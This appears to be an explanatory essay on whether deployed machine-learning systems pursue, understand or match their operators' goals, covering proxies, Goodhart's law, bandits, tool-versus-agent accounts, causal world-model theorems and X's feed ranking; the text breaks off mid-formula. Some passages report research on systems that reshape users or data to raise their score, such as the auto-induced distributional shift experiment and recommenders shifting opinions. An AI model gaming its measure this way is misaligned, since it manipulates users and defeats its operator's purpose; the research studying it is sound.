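# Whether deployed machine learning systems pursue their operators' objectives without understanding them

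## How an operator's goal enters a machine learning system

In machine learning, engineers fit a program, called a model, to recorded data instead of writing its rules by hand. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use such models to rank posts, score patients and set prices. The organisation that deploys a system and decides what it should optimise is the system's operator. People disagree about whether such a system is a tool, which has no aims of its own and whose goals come from outside, or an agent, which selects its actions for their effects on a goal. Some would add that the more capable systems understand the goal, meaning that they grasp what it is about and what achieving it depends on.

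The disagreement affects who is to blame for a failure and how to fix it. Suppose a lender's model turns away people who would have repaid. If the lender had its engineers predict the wrong quantity, the lender is at fault and needs to choose a different target. If the target was right but the model relied on a coincidence in the records, such as a postcode that happened to correlate with default, the remedy is better data and harder testing, and whoever built the model shares the blame. A system that learns from results can also find an unforeseen way to raise its score. In that case a new target may fail in the same way, and the lender has to restrict what the system can do.

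### From purpose to decision

Suppose the owners of an online shop want loyal customers. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (2026) defines a business problem as a measurable gap that an organisation seeks to close, so the owners first have to express loyalty as a number that a computer can maximise. They might count the customers who buy again within a year. Repeat purchase is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of what the owners care about. This proxy also counts a customer who comes back only because no other shop stocks her printer ink.

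The shop would also have to wait a year for each answer, while its servers hold millions of clicks. So the data team trains on clicks, reasoning that people who click are interested, that interested people buy, and that buyers come back. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) describes this substitution as a recurrent fault in research. Some recommenders are meant to prompt purchases and others to hold attention, but researchers often evaluate the purchasing kind on click records, which reflect curiosity and eye-catching pictures more than intention to buy.

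Real firms build longer chains than this. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a case from six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team in the United States. One subsidiary, called CarCorp in the paper, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff defined a good lead as one a dealer could finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. Market analysis suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the task became sorting people by whether they scored above or below 500. The models did little better than chance on the many people with scores near 500, and the company halted the project.

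Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care and found much the same improvising. One set out to predict complications of diabetes, started with heart disease, and switched to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. Several kept hard cut-offs for predictive accuracy but were far more flexible about validity, which is whether the number measures the intended thing, and would give some of it up for simplicity or lower cost. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because accuracy, unlike validity, can be expressed as a single figure. They defend the improvising up to a point, since people who work with the data at hand sometimes find measures that planning in advance would have missed. For the shop, though, this flexibility about validity is a problem, because a team that judges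 itself by accuracy always has a reason to prefer whatever is easy to predict.

The next step is to choose the training objective, the formula that training maximizes or minimizes. For the shop, it could be the standard penalty for forecasts of yes-or-no events. If the model gives a click the probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p* when the visitor clicks and −ln(1 − *p*) when she does not. A forecast of 0.1 therefore brings a penalty of 2.30 if she clicks and 0.11 if she does not. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty over past displays. The choice of formula has its own effects. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had built an essay-scoring tool around the most prominent accuracy measure in the literature. The resulting model almost never gave the top mark, and some students made thirty to sixty attempts at an essay trying to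 get it.

Training produces a model that takes in facts about a visitor and an item and outputs a number such as 0.07, the predicted chance of a click. The model contains no instruction for acting on that number. The operator writes that instruction separately as a decision rule, such as "sort the catalogue by predicted clicks and put the top ten items on the front page". The shop begins to maximise clicks only at this step. Training favoured accurate forecasts, whether of many clicks or none, and if the operator reversed the sort order, the same model would serve to minimise clicks.

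### Who takes the final action

After the decision rule is applied, a person or another piece of software acts. In recommendation, software fills the shop's front page and the visitor decides whether to buy. In analytics, the shop sends its managers a monthly report on which departments are losing customers, and the managers act on the business as a whole, in their own time. In decision support, a member of staff handling a complaint sees a score for that customer and decides whether to offer a refund. The shop could also remove the member of staff and let any score above 0.8 trigger the refund, so that the rule alone makes the decision.

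These names describe uses, and one model can serve all of them. But builders set their standards for the use they have in mind. A data scientist on a mathematics-tutoring platform told Guerdan and colleagues that an imperfect proxy was tolerable there because the application was not high-stakes, and that university admissions might require stricter standards. If the shop later uses its monthly-report score to trigger automatic refunds, it carries over a tolerance for error that nobody chose for refunds. A person in the loop can catch some of the cases where the proxy and the purpose differ, if she has information beyond the score and time to use it.

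### What a system can learn from the effects of its outputs

So far the shop's model has learned from a fixed set of records. This is supervised learning, which means training a model to predict recorded outcomes from examples. While the records stay fixed, the model's outputs can't change them, so training can't use the consequences of the model's own choices. But the shop will probably retrain every night on the day's clicks, and visitors can only click on what the previous model showed them. The outputs then shape the data, though the training formula still treats each record as if the model had no influence on it.

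Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions using the rewards that follow them. Contextual bandits are a family of one-step methods between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Dudik, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) describes a loop in which the system receives some facts about the situation, picks one of several actions, and receives a reward for that action alone. It gets no information about what the other actions would have earned, so it has to try them now and then. In the shop, a bandit would occasionally give the top slot to an item with a middling forecast, record whether the visitor clicked, and adjust its later choices accordingly. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), such methods are so common in online services that in most applications they are not even called bandits.

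A bandit learns only from the immediate effect of its action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which aims to control the sequence of situations that a contextual bandit takes as given. If a misleading advert gets a click today but loses the customer for good, the bandit credits the advert with the click and never counts the lost customer against it.

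Full reinforcement learning can make that connection, because it maximises a sum of rewards over time, *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where the operator sets the discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1. With *γ* at 0, only the present reward counts. At 0.9 per visit, a purchase ten visits from now counts for about 35% of a purchase today. This brings the shop's objective closer to loyalty, but it also widens the range of actions that increase the reward. Good service raises the sum, but so may a stream of notifications that gets customers into a habit they would rather not have, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

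The boundaries between these methods are less firm than the definitions suggest. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. They built a simple prediction task to find out when a learner does the latter. The best honest forecast for each of two quantities was zero, but a forecast above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable later, and so easier to predict. Under ordinary training, learners kept to the honest forecast. The researchers then added an outer loop, which ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, learners often failed the test, even though the formula each one was minimising had not changed.

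The task is artificial and its loophole deliberate, so it cannot show how often this happens in deployed systems. But it shows that knowing a system is "supervised" is not enough to know what the whole arrangement selects for. A shop that tries several versions of its model for a month each and keeps the one that got the most clicks is running an outer loop by hand.

### When the proxy stops tracking the purpose

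In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". To show the arithmetic, suppose the shop's catalogue holds 1,000 items of four kinds.

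| Kind of item | Number of items | Clicks per 100 displays | Returning customers per 1,000 displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 500 | 2 | 10 |
| Good | 400 | 5 | 20 |
| Excellent | 90 | 8 | 30 |
| Bait (misleading picture or price) | 10 | 12 | 0 |

Items picked at random would bring an average of 15.7 returning customers per 1,000 displays. If the shop keeps only the 500 most-clicked items, the figure rises to 21.4, and with the top 100 it reaches 27. With the top 20 it falls to 15, slightly worse than random selection, and with the top ten it falls to zero, even though clicks rise at every step. Across the whole catalogue, the correlation between clicks and returning customers is 0.80, so an analyst who checked the proxy before launch would have approved it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that this kind of breakdown may not be observable at all under weak optimisation.

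Some imperfect proxies do less damage. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways that selecting on a proxy can go wrong. If the proxy is just the goal plus random noise, the items chosen by strong selection tend to fall short of their scores, which are partly luck, but they are still better on average than unselected items. Selection does harm only if there is a further problem, such as a proxy that relates to the goal differently at its extremes, as with the bait items, or people who respond to the measure. Once sellers work out how the front page ranks goods, for example, the shop will have more than ten bait items.

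El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, formalise part of this. They write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, the true goal plus an error, and ask how the correlation between *M* and *G* among the top scorers changes as selection tightens. The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. If goal and error are both normally distributed and the measure correlates with the goal at 0.99, then by their approximation the measure stays informative until selection narrows to about one option in 50 billion. If large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, they suggest that selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counter-productive at the same correlation, and at a correlation of 0.9 the limit is 49%. These limits are warnings about bad cases, not a general law (the shop gained from selection down to the top 10%, with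 a weaker correlation). But they do show that a high correlation on past data is not enough to justify hard optimisation.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, paired true rewards with imperfect proxies in thousands of small artificial environments and optimized each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The researchers call this reversal common but not universal, which seems right, but the rate comes from randomly generated grids and trees and does not carry over to shops or hospitals.

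The practical defence is to keep measuring something closer to the purpose. The tutoring-platform team that Guerdan and colleagues interviewed used pupils' work in an early lesson as a stand-in for reading ability, and checked it against proper test scores from the few schools that had them. The shop could do the same by following a sample of customers for a year and comparing their purchases with their clicks.

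### Three separate claims

People who discuss a system like the shop's tend to treat three claims as one: that the system pursues a goal, that it understands the goal, and that the goal is the one its operator intended. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

Whether a system pursues a goal depends on how it responds when its actions start to have different effects. Suppose that visitors learn to recognize the bait items and stop clicking on them. A bandit would move other goods to the top as the clicks fell. A supervised model that the shop trained last year and never updated would keep ranking the bait first, so saying that it "pursues clicks" is at best shorthand for how the shop uses the model's forecasts. Whether even the bandit's adjustment amounts to agency depends on the account of agency one accepts.

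Whether a system understands its objective depends on what it relies on to make predictions. Click data records what people did but not why, and a model can forecast clicks very well from the brightness of a photograph. To test whether the model has any grasp of loyalty, one would look for cases where the usual correlates of loyalty are present without loyalty, or the reverse.

The third claim is about whether the objective matches the purpose. It can often be judged without examining the model's internals, by reading the formula and asking the owners whether it is what they wanted. But the owners may not have had a definite purpose. Passi and Barocas found that at CarCorp the purpose changed along with the proxies, until a business analyst described the project's failure as a problem of telling apart credit scores near 500, and no longer as one of judging the quality of a lead. Operators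 whose purpose has shifted to fit their data will sincerely report that the system is doing what they intended.

None of the three claims implies another. A model that the shop trained on repeat purchases would have nearly the right target, but it might reach that target by using postcodes, without understanding why people return. A marketing manager who earns a bonus for every click knows what loyalty is but still pursues clicks, and may fill the front page with clickbait. So when a system raises its proxy at the expense of its operator's purpose, that is good evidence that the objective was badly chosen but poor evidence about whether the system understands the purpose, since someone who understood it fully could have done the same.

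## Tool, agent or neither, and how to tell

The shop's bandit selects items for their effect on clicks. Whether that makes it an agent depends on what else an agent needs. Published accounts range from those that require conscious reflection on one's own aims to those that require little more than behaviour an observer can predict by assuming a goal. Accounts of understanding differ just as widely.

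### The case for calling them tools

The historian Yuval Harari said on *The Daily Show* that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) calls this an error. She argues that agents act with forethought and intention, regulate their own conduct and reflect on it, and that machines currently do none of these things. She cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should build intelligent tools to help people flourish, not proxies for human agency.

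Margaryan's view rests mainly on a concern about responsibility. She warns that talk of machine agency takes agency away from individuals and, in practice, gives it to whoever designs and controls the machines. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that "the model decided", but the lender's staff chose what to predict and where to put the cut-off, and the model could not question either choice.

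But the bar is so high that it groups very different things together. A dog would probably fail a test of self-reflection too, and anyone who treated it as a tool would often be surprised by what it did. A pocket calculator and the shop's bandit both fail, yet only the bandit changes what it does when visitors stop clicking. Forethought is also a weaker dividing line than it used to be. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper, updated July 2026) describes AI systems that form and evaluate plans and set themselves sub-goals. It adds that people still specify most of the end goals, so the tool view's claim about where goals come from has held up better than its claim about forethought.

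Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, instead distinguished tools from agents by what the software does after its calculation. He made the distinction in discussions from 2011 onwards about how to build very capable AI safely. Both kinds of software calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and that the tool version would have no reason to trick anyone.

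*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, quotes this proposal and argues that competition will undermine it. If a person takes up half the time of every trading decision, infinitely fast software can only double the rate of trading, and a rival who removes the person will win. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake. Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, because software that can choose which data to gather learns more from less data. And since an agent could always choose to only give advice, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

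Gwern acknowledges that this last step needs enough data for the agent to learn when not to act, and that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption. The economic argument forecasts what operators will buy, but it doesn't settle whether those systems have aims of their own. Gwern's stronger objection to Karnofsky concerns Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. Drivers follow the routes it displays, which changes the traffic from which the software calculates the next routes, and the whole area can slow down when each driver takes the individually fastest road. A human takes the final action every time, yet the outputs still alter what the software measures, so who carries out the action is a separate question from whether its effects feed back into the system.

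### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what an observer gains by crediting a system with a goal, rather than what is inside the system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises his "intentional stance" as the view that an agent is something whose behaviour one can usefully understand as an attempt to optimise an objective. Someone playing against a chess program predicts its moves better by assuming that it is trying to win than by tracing its circuits. The program need not know what chess is. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension" and found it in both the products of evolution and computers. His view allows that a system could pursue clicks very well without understanding anything about them.

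The usual objection is that almost anything can be said to have a goal. Karnofsky observed that one could fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident. Dennett can answer that describing the rock as having a goal isn't useful, because it adds nothing to the physical description. But then the usefulness of such a description depends on the observer. An engineer with a thermostat's wiring diagram can predict its behaviour without mentioning goals, while a guest may find it easier to say that it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees.

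Laurent Orseau and co-authors tried to make the classification independent of the observer by asking how far an objective function compresses the description of a system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that a system with a single yes-or-no choice leaves nothing to compress, and that the method uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it may still classify the rock as an agent. To exclude the rock, we must know what it would have done if the pipe had been wider.

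### The causal test

Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A firm will change its price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock stays the same size whatever happens to the pipe.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on its intended side with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A step to the right therefore reaches the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and a step to the left with probability 0.30. If the experimenters change the cheese's probability of being on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap,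 and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice will start going left. It should also switch if they leave the cheese alone but make the floor so icy that the mouse slips to the opposite side with probability 0.75.

Further interventions reveal the mouse's goal. The experimenters can make finding cheese independent of where the mouse stands. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese. They can also make the mouse's choice have no consequences. If its behaviour still depended on where the cheese was, something other than the prospect of eating would have to explain it. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm and prove that, under their assumptions, it correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system.

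The timing of the change matters. The mouse adapts because it goes through many trials afterwards. If the experimenters swapped the cheese in a single trial, once the mouse had settled into a habit, it would go right as usual. Engineers often put software permanently in that position: they train a model, fix its internal numbers and deploy copies that never learn again. Suppose the shop trains a recommender by reinforcement learning and then freezes it. If visitors had clicked on different items during training, the training would have produced a different policy, so the training process passes the test. If tastes reverse the day after the freeze, the frozen model will in general go on showing the old items, so it fails. (A frozen model could still pass if it received recent results as input and had learned to change course in response to them.)

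Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat in the same way. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its creation process counts as an agent. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

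It is also the most contestable part of the account. Once designers are inside the boundary, nearly any artefact belongs to some agent, so the verdict depends on where the analyst draws it. As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the verdict also depends on which variables she chooses. If she leaves the real goal out of her model but includes its immediate causes, the algorithm will label those causes as the goal. Their proof also assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, which is a strong assumption for deployed software. Still, an operator can specify in advance whether she is asking about the frozen model, the model with its nightly retraining, or the whole company, and get a definite answer for each.

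The test can also reveal incentives that a design diagram leaves out. To stop recommenders from pushing users towards more predictable opinions, Everitt and co-authors proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the operator builds the user model. If the operator fits it to past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to its own influence on people, although the original diagram showed no incentive to do so.

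### Agency from a history of learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks at how a system acquired its behaviour. He starts with the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that behaviour counts as action when it is caused by an internal state that tracks some feature of the environment, and when the state came to cause the behaviour through learning because it tracks that feature. A bird's learned pecking at red pellets meets this definition. So does the behaviour of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that learned to output "panda" from an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas. Butlin sees this as a problem because AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything.

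He therefore adds a condition, which is that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs change later inputs has to influence it, and it has to work towards more of some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, meets the condition. The system stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it adjusts that estimate in proportion to the error

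*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, *γ* is the discount factor and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose the shop sends a customer a free sample. She buys nothing that day, so *R* is 0, but she is now the kind of customer whose best next action has an estimated value of 10, and the old estimate for sending samples was 4. With *γ* at 0.9 the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the estimate for samples goes up although the sample itself earned nothing. AlexNet's training had no term for what comes next. Each picture arrived with its correct label, whatever AlexNet had answered for the one before.

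Butlin counts systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents, but not those trained by supervised learning. He also excludes programs that plan with a model supplied by the programmer, because they don't learn, and language models that have learned only to predict the next word. He says bandits are not generally agents either. They learn which action yields the most reward, but their actions don't change the situation they face next, so they can't learn to exploit effects on later situations.

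Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about whether a reinforcement-learning system is still an agent once it can no longer learn. He says it is, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. In his view, a copy trained by supervised learning to imitate the system exactly would not be an agent. He accepts that two programs can behave identically when only one of them is an agent. But his account explains why a system produces the outputs it does and provides a standard for calling them successes or failures, much as natural selection gives biologists a standard for saying that a heart is supposed to pump blood.

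That may be the right way to think about what goals are, but it is less useful to an operator who wants to know what a system will do next. The original and the copy will both carry on as before when circumstances change, and the causal test gives that answer for both. The two kinds of training can also be hard to tell apart. In the experiment by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, learners with an ordinary prediction formula often came to exploit their influence on later data once an outer loop selected among them. To classify this setup, Butlin would have to look at the loop as well as the formula.

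### Mixed profiles, and agency as something people grant

Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, rates systems on eight dimensions of agency instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. He condenses these dimensions from properties that philosophers, biologists, psychologists and engineers have associated with agency. He then rates a video recommender that its operator has trained by reinforcement learning to maximise watch time. It scores high on goal-directedness and on the coordination of its parts, fairly well on learning, and moderate to high on flexibility. Its autonomy is low to moderate because it acts only when a user prompts it. Its coherence over time is also low to moderate because it has no lasting memory. It scores very poorly on embodiment and on reflection about its own goals.

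Crook thinks this combination creates a particular danger. People recognise agents by their bodies, by movement that starts from within and by persistence over time. A runner who meets a growling dog sees these cues and takes another path. The recommender gives few such cues, but it has the abilities that make an opponent hard to handle, so a user whose long-term plans conflict with more watch time may never become wary of it.

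Crook says the ratings are rough estimates and offers no rule for weighing one dimension against another. A profile is still useful because it can describe a borderline case without having to classify it. Chai and Railton, who use seven capacities, discuss a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and turns itself on and off as the dust level varies. They see little reason to deny it "some title to being an agent", provided one remembers how little it can do. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency on their scale. They note that people don't usually regard image classifiers as agents, since classifiers only predict and categorise.

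Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, object to any such scale. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people grant to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular settings, rather than a property that an individual system has to some degree. They cite a study in which some people who talked with a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not. They want researchers to ask when people begin to hold a machine accountable. They also point out that companies could benefit if the public sees software as the agent, because people may then blame the software instead of the firm.

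Timaite and Castelle make a good point about blame. Employers often answer for what their employees do, so a lender could still be responsible for its software's decisions even if the software were an agent. But their account of agency leaves out a difference that an operator needs to know about. The bandit will demote the bait items when clicks fall, whatever people call it, while a fixed ranking that the shop set last year will not. People's impressions are a poor guide to that difference, and if Crook is right, they are especially poor for recommenders.

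### What understanding would require

None of these accounts settles whether a system understands the goal it pursues. The best-known argument that no computer understands by virtue of its program is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. An English speaker sits in a room and follows English instructions that let him produce correct Chinese sentences without knowing what they mean. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rule is not understanding. As Timaite and Castelle recount, he held that only something with the same causal powers as a brain could think, because meaning depends on mental states directed at things in the world and those states have a biological origin.

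Searle's Chinese room thought experiment makes a strong case that correct outputs are not enough for understanding. But critics have long replied that understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rules and room, in which case the man's ignorance doesn't show that understanding is absent. A hospital or shop also couldn't use Searle's condition to test its software, because if only brain-like causal powers count, no pattern of successes and failures could show that the software understands.

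Another tradition in philosophy treats understanding something as knowing what it depends on. Someone who understands why a bridge stays up can say what would happen if a cable snapped. The philosopher James Woodward similarly connects explanation with the ability to answer questions about how things would have turned out under different conditions. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and is always about something in particular. A pricing model might capture how price affects sales but not how sales affect loyalty. This kind of understanding can be tested by changing one factor at a time and checking whether the model's answers change as they should.

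Searle's defenders can reply that a program might store all these dependencies as more symbols and still mean nothing by them. They may be right about meaning or consciousness, but an operator mostly needs to know whether a system will go wrong when its usual clues stop working. A lender's model that relies on postcodes will misjudge applicants once different kinds of people move into the area. A model that captures what repayment depends on has a better chance of judging them correctly. For the operator's purpose, the relevant kind of understanding is a grasp of what outcomes depend on.

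### When good performance requires a model of the world

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind prove theorems that connect this kind of understanding with performance. They ask whether a system can cope with changed circumstances without having learned what causes what. They describe the environment as a network of variables, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and a probability distribution for each variable given its causes. The system observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. The environment then changes through local interventions, each of which alters a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as holding it at a fixed value.

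Richens and Everitt consider an observer who knows how the utility is calculated and what the system's optimal policy is under every mixture of local interventions. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, the observer can reconstruct the whole causal network that influences the utility. If the policies fall short of the best possible expected utility by up to *δ*, the reconstructed probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to *δ* while *δ* is small, and the reconstructed network may lack weak causal links. They also prove the reverse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these interventions.

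An example with one variable shows how behaviour can reveal a probability. Suppose a mail filter must either block every message in a stream or pass them all, without reading any, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. It should block when more than half of the messages are spam. An examiner replaces a random share *q* of the stream with spam and tells the filter the value of *q*. As she raises *q*, the filter switches from passing to blocking at *q* = 0.375. At the switching point *q* + (1 − *q*)*p* = 0.5, where *p* is the original proportion of spam, so *p* must be 0.2. The filter never output that figure, but it could not have switched at the right point every time without containing it in some form. The proof applies the same idea to whole networks of variables.

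The result depends on restrictive assumptions. The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise one fixed rule would always work. The decision must also have no effect on the variables that determine the utility, which fits forecasting and classification but excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, where actions change the situation. (Judging by its title, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to decisions that do have such effects.) Finally, the system must do well under changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe.

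Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Their system receives an instruction such as "fix the machine by these steps, or else find an engineer and alert her" and chooses actions to carry it out. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The system's failure rate is at most *δ* if its chance of success is always at least (1 − *δ*) times the best achievable chance. If that holds for all goals up to some depth *n* greater than 1, the system's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability *P*, the chance that a given action in one state leads to a given next state. The error in each estimate is at most

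√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For *P* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this limit is about 0.24 when the system can handle sequences of 11 sub-goals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. The researchers extract the estimates by giving the system either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. A competent system pursues the one more likely to succeed, so the researchers can estimate the probabilities from enough of these choices.

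Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from the policy of a system that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if that policy is optimal. Such a system can do its job perfectly without a model of how the world works.

They also tried the method on trained agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had a low average error. The theorem also assumes a finite environment with unchanging rules, in which every state is reachable and the system sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up, drops the requirement that the system see everything, as its title indicates. Richens and colleagues say that the information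 is present in the policy but that the system may not use it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the system knows.

Narrow deployed systems mostly don't meet these conditions. A click model, a credit score and a spam filter each serve one fixed goal, whereas the 2025 theorem is about systems that accept many goals and succeed at long sequences of steps. A bandit optimizes only one step ahead, which doesn't require a world model. The 2024 theorem does cover the form of a forecasting task, but only for models that stay accurate under a very wide range of changes, which good results on data like the training data don't establish. Operators can still take a warning from it, because in the problems it covers, a model that has learned only correlates, and no causal structure, must do badly under some change of circumstances, however well it performs today. Systems that take open-ended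 instructions, including those built on language models, come closer to the 2025 conditions, but whether a particular system meets them has to be tested by experiment.

### Four questions and three machines

People who disagree about the word "agent" can often agree on the facts about a particular system. The answers to four questions give the facts these accounts rely on.

1. **Who set the goal?** The tool view and the argument about blame both depend on this.
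2. **Do the effects of the system's outputs feed back into its later choices?** Butlin requires this of an agent, along with learning that exploits it.
3. **Would its behaviour adapt if its actions had different effects?** This is the causal test.
4. **Does the system represent what the goal is about?** This asks about understanding, in the sense of grasping what success depends on.

The answers for three simple machines show that the questions are independent of one another.

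| | Thermostat | Spam filter, trained once | Click-maximising bandit, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The maker and the householder | The mail provider | The shop |
| Do effects feed back? | Yes, through the room's temperature | No | Yes, through clicks |
| Would it adapt? | No | No | Yes, to changed effects on clicks |
| Does it represent what the goal is about? | No | At most in part | No |

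A thermostat uses feedback but does not adapt. When the heater has warmed the room, the thermostat senses the warmth and switches the heater off. But the link from "cold" to "on" is fixed, so the thermostat cannot adjust if someone alters the heater. Nothing in it corresponds to the householder's comfort, or to an open window cooling the room.

By Karnofsky's definitions, the spam filter is a tool if it only displays a warning and an agent if it moves the message to a junk folder, though the model is the same in both cases. Retraining it every week on users' reports would help it follow new kinds of spam, but the causal test concerns a different ability. If a software fault sent every message marked as spam to the top of the inbox, users would keep reporting the same messages, the retrained filter would keep marking them, and the inbox would get worse. An engineer would have to notice the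 fault, so the provider, including its staff, adapts in this case. A genuine fraud warning from a bank is a good test of what the filter represents, because it shares much of its vocabulary with fraudulent messages. A filter that blocks the warning has probably learned to detect the vocabulary rather than the deception.

The bandit adapts by itself, but not immediately. The bait items in the shop's catalogue drew 12 clicks per 100 displays. Suppose that after 1,000 displays of one of them, visitors learn to avoid it and its rate drops to 2 per 100. A bandit that averages all its past results will show the item about 670 more times before its average falls below the 8 clicks per 100 of an excellent item. A bandit that gave more weight to recent results would switch sooner. Kenton and colleagues' test classifies the bandit as goal-directed for as long as the learning stays on. Butlin would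 not call it an agent, because today's display doesn't change which visitor comes next, but Butlin and Kenton's group would predict the same behaviour.

The bandit adapts only to what its reward records, so it still doesn't penalize the bait for driving customers away for good. For each item, or each combination of item and visitor, it stores only an estimated click rate. A competitor's script that clicked on the bait all night would raise that estimate as much as satisfied customers would.

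## X's feed and the weights the company sets

The social network X, called Twitter until July 2023, ranks posts by a score. A model predicts what a user will do with each post, and a formula turns those predictions into the score. X has published much of the code, so outsiders can see which parts of the ranking the model learned and which X's staff set. Researchers have also compared the feed with a chronological one, which gives some evidence of how ranking by this kind of score affects people.

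### How a post gets its place

According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X released the code behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to. X updated the release in May. In the introduction to the repository, xai-org/x-algorithm, X (2026) describes what happens when a user opens the app.

The software first fetches the user's recent likes, replies and other actions. It then gathers candidate posts, some of which are recent posts by accounts the user follows. To find the others, a model encodes the user as one list of numbers and each post as another, and picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

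The remaining candidates go to a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies current language models. X adapted the code from Grok-1, a language model released by Musk's company xAI. For each post, the network outputs the probabilities of 15 user actions instead of text. Eleven indicate interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post or following its author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. The predictions for each post depend only on that post and the user's history, not on the other candidates in the batch.

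A separate piece of code then computes

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(repost) + …

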